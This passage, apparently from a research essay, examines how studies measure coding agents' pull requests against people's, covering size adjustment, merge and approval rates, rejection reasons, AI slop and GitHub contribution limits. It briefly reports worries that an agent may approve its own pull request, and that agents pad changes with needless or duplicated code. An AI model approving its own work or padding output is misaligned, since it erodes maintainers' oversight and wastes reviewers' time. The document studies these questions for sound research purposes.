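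Tests should be counted separately because they make the diff longer but the rest of it easier to trust. A project that penalized long pull requests without excluding tests from the count would discourage agents and people from writing tests.

Deleting lines leaves less code to maintain, and *Merged, Not Measured* finds that projects merge agents' performance fixes more often when the fixes remove code. Diff size is the sum of added and deleted lines, and an edited line counts as one of each, so correcting a single character on 50 lines gives a diff size of 100. A comparison of agents and people should at least give separate medians for added and deleted lines, excluding generated files and tests.

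### When to adjust for size

A long human pull request usually means someone spent time on it, and often that the task was hard. The length of an agent's pull request shows neither, since an agent may write 300 lines because the task needs them, or because it repeats code, handles cases that can't occur or builds something nobody asked for. The reviewer still has to read them all. At the pace of di Biase and colleagues' reviewers, the median silent agent change of 302 lines would take about 43 minutes to review, compared with 10 minutes for the median human change of 71 lines.

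This makes it hard to decide whether a study should adjust for size. Suppose that maintainers merge 80% of 100-line changes and 60% of 300-line changes, whoever wrote them, and that the rate falls steadily in between. People submit 100-line changes and an agent submits 300-line ones. The raw gap is 20 percentage points, and adjusting for size reduces it to zero. The right answer depends on how many lines the agent's tasks really needed:

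| Lines the agent's tasks needed | Needless lines | Gap due to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 points |
| 200 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 | 200 | 20 points |

Statisticians call size a *confounder* in the first row, where adjusting for it makes the comparison fair, and a *mediator* in the last row, where adjusting for it hides the agent's fault. Real data probably contains both cases, so a study should report the gap with and without the adjustment.

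In Barrak and colleagues' matched pairs, agents introduced 400 configuration problems and people 416, or 0.055 and 0.064 for each configuration changed, so allowing for size made little difference. The merge rates are harder to interpret because the study adjusted for size, month and infrastructure tool all at once. That adjustment cut the silent agents' lead over people from 8.5 to 6.2 points and widened the disclosed agents' deficit from 2.6 to 4.2. The agents' changes were longer, so if projects had been less willing to merge long changes, adjusting for size alone should have made the agents look better. Since both agent figures got worse, either long infrastructure changes were no harder to merge, or the month and tool had a larger effect in the other direction. Adjusting for size in a separate step would have shown which explanation was right.

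*Reviewing Beyond the Change* compares how fast comments about code outside the change increase with repository size for agents and for people. The increase was 1.15 times as fast for agents, both before and after adjusting for the size of the pull request. One would expect the adjustment to make no difference when the two groups' pull requests are equally long.

It is better to adjust for the size of the task than for the size of the change. When an agent and a person have worked on the same issue, the person's change gives a rough idea of how much code the issue needed. Otherwise, a researcher can use a measure that is harder to inflate. *Who Finishes the Job?* controls for the number of files in a change, leaving out boilerplate. Wordy code within a file doesn't affect this count, though unnecessary new files would.

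Researchers can also look for needless code directly. Agents seem prone to writing it, since their code in SlopCodeBench was much more verbose than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study of the crewAI project by Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that agents often missed chances to reuse existing code. If an agent writes a 40-line copy of a function the project already has, the copy may pass every test and contain no code smells. Adjusting for size would treat the extra lines as part of a bigger task.

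A maintainer can check a sample of agent and human pull requests by asking two reviewers which lines they would remove, without telling them who wrote each change. For the agent's changes, the maintainer can also use an easier test, which is to ask the agent for a shorter version that passes the same tests and compare the two. If the shorter version does everything the task required and is just as clear, the lines it dropped were unnecessary.

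## What a merge or a rejection shows

A merge means that a maintainer accepted a change. GitHub stores this outcome for every pull request, so most studies of agents report merge rates. A high rate doesn't prove that the code is good, because the outcome also depends on who submits a change and who has the right to merge it, as researchers found long before coding agents appeared.

### What affects merging for people

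Zhang and colleagues collected 95 factors that might affect merging, nearly all from earlier studies, and included 46 in their main model. The table shows the five strongest, followed by three that describe the change. Each odds ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a factor varies), so that factors with different units can be compared.

| Factor | Odds ratio for a merge | Share of the explained variation |
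|---|---|---|
| Submitter also closed the pull request | 0.52 | 31.2% |
| Time it stayed open | 0.61 | 21.1% |
| Earlier reviews by the person who closed it | 1.53 | 13.5% |
| Someone commented on it | 0.63 | 12.0% |
| Submitter is a core member | 1.29 | 5.3% |
| Number of commits | 1.30 | 4.5% |
| Includes a test | 1.02 | 0.01% |
| Lines of source code changed | 1.00 | under 0.01% |

In 43.6% of cases, the submitter closed their own pull request. These pull requests were merged less often than others, even though core members often merge their own work. This is probably because "closing" includes withdrawing, and any contributor can withdraw a pull request after a reviewer points out a problem, while only some can merge one.

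Several of the strongest factors describe what happened after submission. A long wait or a comment may mean that reviewers had found something wrong, so these factors don't show what maintainers look for in a change. The same goes for the number of commits, which had a higher odds ratio when someone other than the submitter closed the pull request (1.46, compared with 1.23), probably because contributors add commits when reviewers ask for corrections.

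Maintainers may still consider the code, even though the results for tests and size were near zero. In projects with automated builds and tests, the share of builds that failed accounted for 18% of the explained variation, and a higher share went with lower odds of a merge.

In a 2014 study, Tsay and colleagues examined 659,501 pull requests. Their main result, according to *Merged, Not Measured*, was that earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. In another 2014 study, Gousios and colleagues examined 350 pull requests that had closed without a merge. Gousios and colleagues found that coordination and communication problems played a larger part than defects in the code, according to Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*.

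Automation bots did much worse than people even before agents arrived. Wyrich and colleagues (2021) found that projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Some of that gap probably comes from library updates that were replaced before they were merged. The gap also varies between bots. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that maintains shared software for analyzing scientific data. The odds of closing without a merge were 4.10 times as high for bots' pull requests as for people's, but the model also gave a separate odds ratio of 0.29 for Renovate, a bot that updates libraries. If both ratios apply to Renovate's pull requests, their odds of closing without a merge were only about 1.2 times as high as for people's (4.10 × 0.29). The same calculation gives 12.6 for Dependabot, another library updater,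 which had a ratio of 3.07.

### Agents that work under a user's account

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* compared pull requests that developers made with Claude Code to ones they wrote without it. The merge rates were fairly close, at 83.8% with Claude Code and 91.0% without it. The merged pull requests also took about the same time to merge, with medians of 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without it.

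Similar shares of the merged pull requests seem to have needed no revision, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of people's. This measure is rough because it treats any pull request with only one commit as unrevised. A pull request opened with three finished commits would count as revised, and one whose only commit was replaced with a corrected version would not. Of the 214 Claude Code pull requests with later commits, 47.7% included a bug fix in those commits. There is no matching figure for people, so it's unclear whether this is unusually high. Claude Code helped write later commits in 41.1% of the 214, so people didn't make all the revisions on their own.

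In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues modeled the outcomes of agent and human pull requests from the popular repositories in AIDev's second release. They grouped 64 features into six families and measured how much worse the model fitted without each family. Features of the submitter, such as follower count and past reviews, mattered most, accounting for 69% of the model's fit for human pull requests and 76% for agent ones.

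These shares are less informative than they look. The same family of features includes whether the submitter also closed the pull request, which here multiplied the odds of a merge by 219 for people and 5,419 for agents. Zhang and colleagues had found that it lowered the odds. Ratios this large suggest that the feature partly duplicates the outcome. For example, Yoshioka and colleagues counted open pull requests as unmerged, and an open pull request can't have been closed by its submitter.

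In the same study, the account that submitted the pull request also merged it for 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. Yoshioka and colleagues warn that an agent might be approving its own work. More often, the person using the agent did the merging, because Codex, which opened most of these pull requests, works under its user's account.

The merge rates vary with the type of account. The merge rates in the table come from Nakashima and colleagues, who left out open pull requests. The last column comes from the agents' performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, except for the human figure, which is from Yoshioka and colleagues.

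| Author | Account that opens the pull request | Merge rate | Merges made by the same account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | User's | 85.8% | 81% |
| Human | Own | 82.6% | 57.6% |
| Cursor | User's | 74.6% | 95% |
| Claude Code | User's | 71.3% | 84% |
| Devin | Bot's | 55.5% | None recorded |
| Copilot | Bot's | 55.0% | None recorded |

Every agent that works under its user's account has a higher merge rate than the two with bot accounts. The agents also work on different tasks in different projects, so the type of account can't explain the whole difference. But a developer who runs Codex and likes the result can often merge it at once, while a pull request from Devin has to wait until a person acts on it.

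### Merging with and without approval

*Merged, Not Measured* lets us estimate how much this matters. It compares 1,059 agent pull requests (almost all by Devin) with 953 human ones, opened in five repositories between January and June 2025. It also records whether each one had third-party approval, meaning formal approval from an account other than the author's.

| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
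| Had third-party approval | 35% | 53% |
| Merge rate with approval | 95% | 96% |
| Merge rate without approval | 12% | 61% |
| Overall merge rate | 41% | 80% |

All these figures describe the same pull requests, so the first three rows should reproduce the fourth:

- agent: 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.12 = 0.41
- human: 0.53 × 0.96 + 0.47 × 0.61 = 0.80

We can see where the gap of 39 percentage points comes from by changing one row at a time. If agents' approval rate had stayed the same but their unapproved pull requests had been merged as often as people's, their overall merge rate would have been 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.61, or 73%, which is 32 points higher. Replacing the 61% in the human figures with the agents' 12% lowers the human rate by 23 points. This effect is smaller because a smaller share of human pull requests lacked approval.

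| Row changed | Agents with the human figure | People with the agents' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share with approval | 41% → 56% (+15 points) | 80% → 73% (−6 points) |
| Merge rate with approval | 41% → 41% (+0.4 points) | 80% → 79% (−0.5 points) |
| Merge rate without approval | 41% → 73% (+32 points) | 80% → 57% (−23 points) |

Merges without approval therefore account for 23 to 32 of the 39 points, and the difference in approval accounts for 6 to 15. Most of the gap arises among pull requests that nobody else approved, although *Merged, Not Measured* concludes that agents fall behind at the approval step.

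Authors themselves merged 88% of the human pull requests that went in without approval, so about a quarter of all human pull requests (0.47 × 0.61 × 0.88) were merged by their authors without anyone else's approval. Some of that code was surely good, and maintainers give permission to merge to people whose work they trust. But because nobody else had to approve these changes, the merges aren't evidence that human code passed a test that the agents' code failed.

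If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rates are similar, at 39% for agents and 35% for people. This comparison favors the agents for two reasons. First, when people merged their own pull requests, nobody else could merge them. Second, when a developer asks Devin for a change and then merges it, the merge counts as someone else's because Devin's account is the author. If the same developer had written the change by hand, it would count as merged by its author. Third-party approval has the same flaw, since a user who approves work they requested from Devin counts as an independent reviewer.

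Agents got approval less often even after adjustment for the author's formal role in the project, the size of the change and the repository, with odds 0.23 times those of humans. The pooled figures combine two very different patterns. In airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, someone other than the author approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests (43%) but only 17 of 162 human ones (10%). The project still merged 94% of the human ones, mostly because authors merged their own, and 42% of the agent ones, so the gap in merge rates comes almost entirely from people's permission to merge. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the gap begins with approval. Someone else approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests (11%) and 205 of 284 human ones (72%).

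A separate set of 358 closed performance fixes, from a wider mix of projects, gives a similar result. Other accounts had approved 24% of the agent fixes and 41% of the human ones, and projects merged about 95% of the approved fixes in both groups. Given the overall merge rates of 40% and 79%, projects must have merged about 23% of the unapproved agent fixes and 69% of the unapproved human ones.

### The same deletion under two names

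A pull request can go unapproved for reasons other than its code, so low approval doesn't necessarily mean that the agents' code was worse. This happened in one crewAI case, where Devin opened a pull request that deleted two lines. According to its description, those lines were adding each tool result to a language model's prompt twice. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a review that an AI tool had written. Nobody approved the change, and after eight days Devin closed it for inactivity.

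Four weeks later, a developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it.

The human developer behind the second pull request could ask a colleague to look at it, answer questions and press the merge button. The reviewer may also have trusted the developer's judgment that the deletion was safe, which is reasonable when checking a change would take longer than making it. Or the problem may have become more pressing in the meantime. We can't tell which of these mattered, but a study based on merge rates would record the same edit as a failure for the agent and a success for the human.

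Nobody knows how common such cases are, because projects rarely receive the same change twice. A fairer test would be to submit similar changes under randomly assigned human or bot accounts, with the maintainers' consent.

### Why pull requests close without a merge

A rejection is even harder to interpret than a merge, because maintainers often give no reason for it. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. They found no explanation for most of the rejections in both groups (69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people).

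Other researchers found smaller shares. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers security-related changes, and *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers bug fixes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude pull requests that only bots had reviewed.

| Study | Rejected pull requests | No reason found |
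|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 by agents | 69.0% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 109 by people | 62.4% |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | 92 by Claude Code | 64.1% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 performance fixes by agents | 61% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | Security changes by agents | 38.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 by agents | 33.1% |
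| *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* | 326 bug fixes by agents | 4.0% |

The samples differ, but the range from 4% to 69% probably also depends on what the researchers counted as a reason. Peralta and colleagues treated a failed test as evidence of a fault even if nobody had mentioned the failure. Researchers who rely on written explanations would classify such a pull request as unexplained.

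When there is a reason for a rejection, it often has little to do with the quality of the code. Many pull requests are rejected because they duplicate other work or because another solution replaced them. Duplicates were about a quarter of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues examined. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, another solution had replaced 9.2% of the rejected agent pull requests and 15.6% of the human ones.

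Other pull requests close because nobody acts on them. Devin withdraws its own after about a week without activity, and these closures made up 32.1% of its rejections in that sample. *Merged, Not Measured* found 37 performance fixes that Devin had closed with its standard inactivity message, 26 of which had no human comments.

Automatic closing lowers Devin's merge rate relative to people's. Most merge rates leave out open pull requests, so a person's neglected pull request doesn't count against them while it stays open, but Devin's counts as a rejection after a week. If 32.1% of Devin's rejections in AIDev were automatic closings, leaving them out would raise its merge rate from 55.5% to about 65%.

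Sometimes the agent's service fails before there is any code to judge. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejected bug fixes to such failures, including one where Copilot had reached its request limit and others with no commits. The user still didn't get the work done, so these cases belong in a measure of whether an agent finishes its tasks, but they aren't evidence about whether its finished code is reliable.

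Peralta and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how many rejections come from faults in the agent's work. Of the 353 rejections they studied, 35.7% had signs of a fault, such as failed tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had other reasons, such as duplication, inactivity or a submission that was only a test, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Faults could therefore account for between 35.7% and 68.8% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones involved a fault.

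Signs of a fault appeared in 47.8% of Codex's rejected pull requests and 24.2% of Devin's. Devin's lower share doesn't mean its code is better, because Devin had many more rejections, and its inactivity rule closes some pull requests for reasons unrelated to faults.

The same data shows how much the treatment of rejections can change a merge rate. The sample came from 9,799 pull requests, of which projects merged 6,179. If the shares above hold for all the rejected ones, the merge rate could be any of these:

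| Rejections that count | Calculation | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,179 / 9,799 | 63% |
| Faults and unexplained closures | 6,179 / 8,670 | 71% |
| Faults only | 6,179 / 7,471 | 83% |

Comparing the 83% with an ordinary human merge rate would be misleading, because human pull requests also close for reasons unrelated to their code. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, about 22% of rejected agent pull requests and 28% of rejected human ones were closed because they were inactive, replaced, outdated, experimental, opened to test automated checks, or submitted to the wrong place. Any rule for excluding rejections should apply to both groups.

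The stated reasons for rejection give little evidence that maintainers reject agents' code for bugs more often than human code. Bugs or broken compatibility were the main reason for 1.1% of agent rejections and 0.9% of human ones, while poor design choices were the main reason for 0.9% of agent rejections and 5.5% of human ones. But the human percentages represent one and six pull requests, and maintainers may put more effort into explaining a design problem to a person who could learn from it. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), a study of stalled open-source contributions, also found that technical and testing problems explained only about 7% of cases.

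The small human sample also weakens another finding. Nakashima and colleagues list seven reasons for rejection that appeared only among agent pull requests, including excessive size and distrust of AI-generated code. Distrust appeared once in 545 agent rejections, so at the same rate it would probably not appear among the 109 human ones. Excessive size appeared eight times, so at the same rate a sample of 109 would contain about one or two cases, and could easily contain none.

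### What a merge rate measures

A merge rate measures how often a project accepts a contributor's changes under its own rules. The rate is useful because a maintainer who merges nine out of ten of an agent's pull requests is getting something from them, while an agent whose pull requests are mostly never merged is probably wasting someone's time. But it is hard to tell how much of the rate is due to the code itself.

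The share of earlier agent pull requests a project has merged predicts well whether it will merge a new one. *Merged, Not Measured* grouped agents' performance fixes by this share. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged more than about 90% merged 84%. Including a test made no clear difference. Projects merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't.

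A project may often merge an agent's work out of habit or because its rules are lenient. It may also do so because the agent does well on that kind of code, or because a skilled developer gives the agent suitable tasks and checks the results.

There is also some direct evidence that the code affects whether a fix is merged. The researchers showed a language model 40 pairs of performance fixes without their outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. Asked which fix it would merge, the model picked the merged one in 33 pairs, when guessing would give about 20. This may overstate the difference maintainers could see at first, since some merged fixes had already been improved during review. The model's training data may also have included these public pull requests.

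A merge is weaker evidence when nobody reviewed the change. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found that 79.1% had no visible corrections by a reviewer and no revisions in response to feedback. The code may have needed no changes, the agent's user may have checked it before submitting it, or nobody may have looked closely. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, merged a 19-line change by Codex four minutes after opening it. The change was meant to save frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recalculate it, but the code never stored the value it needed to recognize audio it had already processed. For decoded audio, it therefore repeated the calculation every time. The pull request still counts as a success in Codex's merge rate. When researchers ran 30 other merged performance fixes, nine brought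 no clear gain or made the software slower.

An agent's pull request may also be merged because a reviewer helped improve it. Reviewers had added their own commits to 7.7% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, and the agent had revised its work after feedback in another 7.7%. One or the other happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, compared with one of Codex's 167. Two agents with the same merge rate could therefore need very different amounts of help.

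Maintainers can learn more by sorting the outcomes than by calculating one rate. For agents and people separately, they can count the pull requests that fall into each of these groups:

- **Merged with independent approval.** The approver neither wrote the change nor ran the agent that did.
- **Merged without independent approval.** This includes changes that authors or agents' users merged themselves.
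- **Closed because of a fault.** A reviewer, a failed test or the author identified a problem in the change.
- **Closed for another known reason.** Examples are duplicates, experiments and automatic closure.
- **Closed for no known reason.** In their own project, maintainers can often ask the person who closed it.

The first and third groups are the most informative about code quality. The fairest comparison comes from projects that require independent approval for every merge, because human and agent pull requests then face the same requirement. Even then, the approver usually knows whether a person or a bot submitted the change, which may influence the decision. Maintainers could remove that influence in a trial by having one colleague open all the pull requests, without telling reviewers whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

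## How cheap contributions change reviewing

An approval is good evidence about a change only if the reviewer examined it carefully. Researchers can't watch reviewers, so they rely on traces such as comments and the time before approval. These were weak evidence of review quality even when people wrote all the code, and they are weaker now that an agent can write the change, the review and the reply. Agents have also made pull requests so easy to produce that some projects restrict who can open them, which changes the data available to later studies.

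### Review and defects in human code

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether poorly reviewed parts of a project had more defects later. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK, which handles 3D graphics, and ITK, which handles medical image analysis. For each directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release.

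*Review coverage* is the share of a directory's changes that went through review. After adjustment for factors such as size and earlier defects, higher coverage went with fewer defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK, but made no clear difference in Qt 5.1 or ITK. The raw counts for Qt give the opposite impression:

| Release | Defects where every change had a review | Defects in other directories |
|---|---|---|
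| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 directories (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 directories (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |

Only the difference in Qt 5.1 was statistically significant, but the adjusted model showed no effect for that release. This may be because the model adjusts for the number of occasional contributors, its strongest factor for that release.

*Review participation* is how much reviewers engage with a change. McIntosh and colleagues measured it by the share of changes that only the author approved, the share that reviewers approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share that nobody but the author commented on. They looked only at directories with full review coverage, and VTK had too few of these to analyze. A higher share of changes without discussion was associated with more defects in all three remaining releases, while each of the other two measures was associated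 with defects in one. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five additional defects for a directory where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) had trouble confirming this in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, which repeated the analysis on the same Qt data and then on Google Chrome. Many of the measures overlap, and the results depended on which ones the researchers kept. Adding the review measures raised the share of variation the model explained from 61% to 62% in Qt 5.0 and from 64% to 66% in Qt 5.1. Earlier defects, size and authorship had much stronger links to later defects.

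Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures depend on one another and found only indirect links between review and defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

The link between participation and defects is therefore weak and unstable, but reviewing may still be useful. Qt and Chrome reviewed nearly everything, so there was little unreviewed code to compare with, and the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes that quality tends to rise when people review changes, especially if the reviewers are experienced and know the project.

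### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared reviews of 9,616 agent pull requests with reviews of 5,574 human ones from the same repositories in AIDev. They first removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly a sixth of the original human group, because bots or agents had opened them.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
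|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Had a person among the reviewers | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| *Among those with a review:* | | |
| Only agents reviewed | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Agents and people reviewed | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Only people reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| *Among people's comments:* | | |
| Commands to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in agent and human pull requests about equally often, but they did different things. On agent pull requests, about a quarter of their comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error or run the tests again. Someone who gives such a command may have read the code carefully or may just be passing on an error message.

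Counting all comments hides this difference. The agent pull requests had 23,081 comments, or 2.4 each, and the human ones had 10,001, or 1.8 each, so agents seem to get a third more attention. After removing comments by agents, commands to agents and messages to or from other automation, 4,164 comments (0.43 per pull request) remain on the agent pull requests and 4,128 (0.74 per pull request) on the human ones, so agents get about 40% less attention. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "done".

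Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or type of change, so the difference in recorded review may partly reflect simpler work. Some people also read code without commenting, especially if they ran the agent themselves, so the true amount of review could be higher for either group.

Response times have become harder to interpret too. A detailed reply within minutes once suggested that the contributor knew the code and wanted the change merged. Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for running database queries, reports in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that he gets what look like unedited AI answers that quickly and learns little from them. A fast approval may likewise come from a reviewer who relied on an AI tool. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026), Lamb says it is increasingly common for maintainers to approve changes seemingly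 because a coding agent has done so.

A human comment may also contain an agent's analysis. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, runs reviews by Claude and ChatGPT before reading a contributor's code line by line. De Icaza (2026) says in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that these reviews find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He can then pass the findings on to the contributor, and a study would count his comment as human review. McIntosh and colleagues could leave out automated comments because tools posted them under their own names, but researchers can no longer assume that an agent's analysis will appear under the agent's name.

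### What contributors want

Writing a pull request by hand takes time and some knowledge of the project. Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that this effort once worked as a filter. Many people gave up before submitting anything, so a finished pull request showed that its author had put effort into it. Even a poor one could be worth reviewing, because the newcomer might improve and stay. A volunteer mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that reviewers could once tell from a patch what the contributor had found confusing, but that code from a language model hides this.

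An agent has no reputation of its own to lose if its code fails. The person running it may want a working fix for software they use, which gives them a reason to test the change and answer reviewers' questions. Others want a public record of contributions to show employers, and for that purpose the number of merged pull requests can matter more than what the changes do.

A maintainer's guess about a contributor's motive can decide whether a pull request is merged. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The contributor had no known history with the project and had used Claude. Neil found the changes "harmless and correct" but closed all three without comment, because they seemed intended to help the contributor's profile rather than the project. All three would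 count as failures by the agent when calculating its merge rate.

Some projects use an agent's idea without merging its pull request. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers, one of whom said they redid minor fixes by hand to avoid crediting a bot. Wasser has also heard of people using agents to build an account's reputation with valid contributions before using the account to do harm. If that becomes common, a history of merged work will be weaker evidence that a contributor is trustworthy.

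Afroz and colleagues looked for effects of contributions that take little effort to produce in 294 popular repositories. They used the weekly pattern from 2023 and 2024 to predict 2025. The repositories received about 520 more pull requests a week than predicted (6.8%). The merge rate for one-time contributors, who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository, was 18% lower than predicted, at roughly 41% instead of 50%.

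One-time contributors accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from accounts that had contributed more than once, which would include an account that sent a dozen in one afternoon. The analysis can't separate agents from other causes, because it had no comparison group and didn't identify which pull requests involved AI. Maintainers may have merged less from strangers partly because they had become more suspicious of them.

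### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers use the term *AI slop* for AI-generated contributions of low quality or little value, and they often rename a pull request to mark it as slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests with this or a similar term in the title or a label. The search found 1,959 matches up to July 2026, and removing false matches left 1,786.

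Projects had closed 97.9% of these pull requests without merging them, half within about six hours. They had merged 11, and 27 were still open. Contributors disclosed their use of AI from the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked.

The 97.9% is not a failure rate for agents, because maintainers usually apply the term "slop" to changes they are rejecting. Suppose a project receives 1,000 agent pull requests, merges 700 and closes 300, and its maintainers label 50 of the closed ones as slop. A search for the label would find 50 pull requests, none of them merged, although the project merged 70% of the agent pull requests it received. To calculate a failure rate, Raskin and colleagues would also need the agent pull requests that nobody labeled.

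The sample has other gaps:

- Maintainers flagged 117 pull requests simply because they looked AI-generated, so some may be human work.
- Many maintainers close poor pull requests without using any of the search terms.
- Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python tool Click, supplied 42% of the cases.

The disclosure figure doesn't describe agent users in general either. Breaking a project's AI policy was the most common stated reason for flagging or closing a pull request, and some of those policies require disclosure. The sample may therefore overrepresent contributors who hid their use of AI.

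The study is more useful for showing what slop looks like. The median flagged pull request had one commit and changed 37 lines in two files, and two-thirds of the flagged pull requests referred to an existing issue. The human pull requests that Gousios and colleagues studied in 2014, before coding agents, had the same median number of commits and files, and projects merged 85% of them. Counting commits or files would therefore do little to help a maintainer spot slop.

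The number of flagged pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, though some of that growth may reflect wider use of the word "slop". Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests.

### Three experiences of the same change

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. So many test runs were waiting that some took more than seven hours to start, until the project moved the tests to contributors' own copies of the code.

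Lamb still sees a lot of generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Persistent reviewing could improve it. One change began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests and had 191 when the project merged it. But that took time from someone who understood the system, and few people do. DataFusion now limits outside contributors to three open pull requests. It also quickly closes pull requests from prolific accounts that leave questions unanswered or reply with unedited agent output.

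De Icaza's experience has been much better. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm now involve AI, and over the past year their fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. He sees each pull request as evidence that a real user ran into a problem. He may finish an important fix himself if the contributor disappears.

Better models could explain much of the improvement, but de Icaza's early and later examples came from different sources. He found many of the early failures in other people's copies of SwiftTerm, and the owners never submitted those changes. The later fixes came from contributors who thought them good enough to send. The two maintainers also seem to get different contributors. De Icaza describes users repairing software they depend on, while Lamb describes accounts that send changes to more than 20 projects in a month.

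Some projects refuse outside pull requests while using agents heavily themselves. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The maintainers of Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, faced more than 1,000 open issues and nearly 800 pull requests in June 2026. They set up agents to reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests.

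Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, said in a video that he trusts an agent whose instructions he has tuned and whose past fixes he has seen succeed. An outside contributor may use the same model, but the maintainers don't know what instructions it had or how many failed attempts the contributor discarded. So a project that rejects work from outside agents hasn't necessarily concluded that agents write bad code.

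### How limits change the data

In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub extended the feature to all of an organization's repositories together (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Pull requests that an agent opens for a contributor count toward that contributor's limit.

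According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, the limits are meant to make contributors choose which changes most deserve a review.

A limit can raise an agent's merge rate without any change in the agent. In this made-up project, regular contributors and outsiders both use the same agent, and the limit only reduces how much the outsiders send:

| Who used the agent | Merged before the limit | Merged after the limit |
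|---|---|---|
| Regular contributors | 85 of 100 (85%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Outsiders | 60 of 200 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Everyone | 145 of 300 (48%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |

The overall rate rises from 48.3% to 66.7%, although neither group's own rate improves. In practice, outsiders would probably also hold back their weakest changes, which would raise the overall rate further.

Limits on open pull requests can also lower the acceptance rate. Contributors who reach the limit have to close an older pull request or wait for a maintainer to act before submitting another. If they close one that nobody has reviewed, it will appear in the data as a rejection. They may also leave more work as drafts, so a study's results could depend on whether it counts drafts.

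Other restrictions affect the data differently. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that *closing pull requests* is the most common response to slop in the AI policies of popular projects, making up 48.4% of the countermeasures it identified. The database tool PocketBase is temporarily accepting pull requests only from existing collaborators, so its new data doesn't cover outsiders. Flue closes every outsider's pull request without merging it, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the project's own agent later makes the same fix, the data will show a failure for the outsider and a success for the project's agent.

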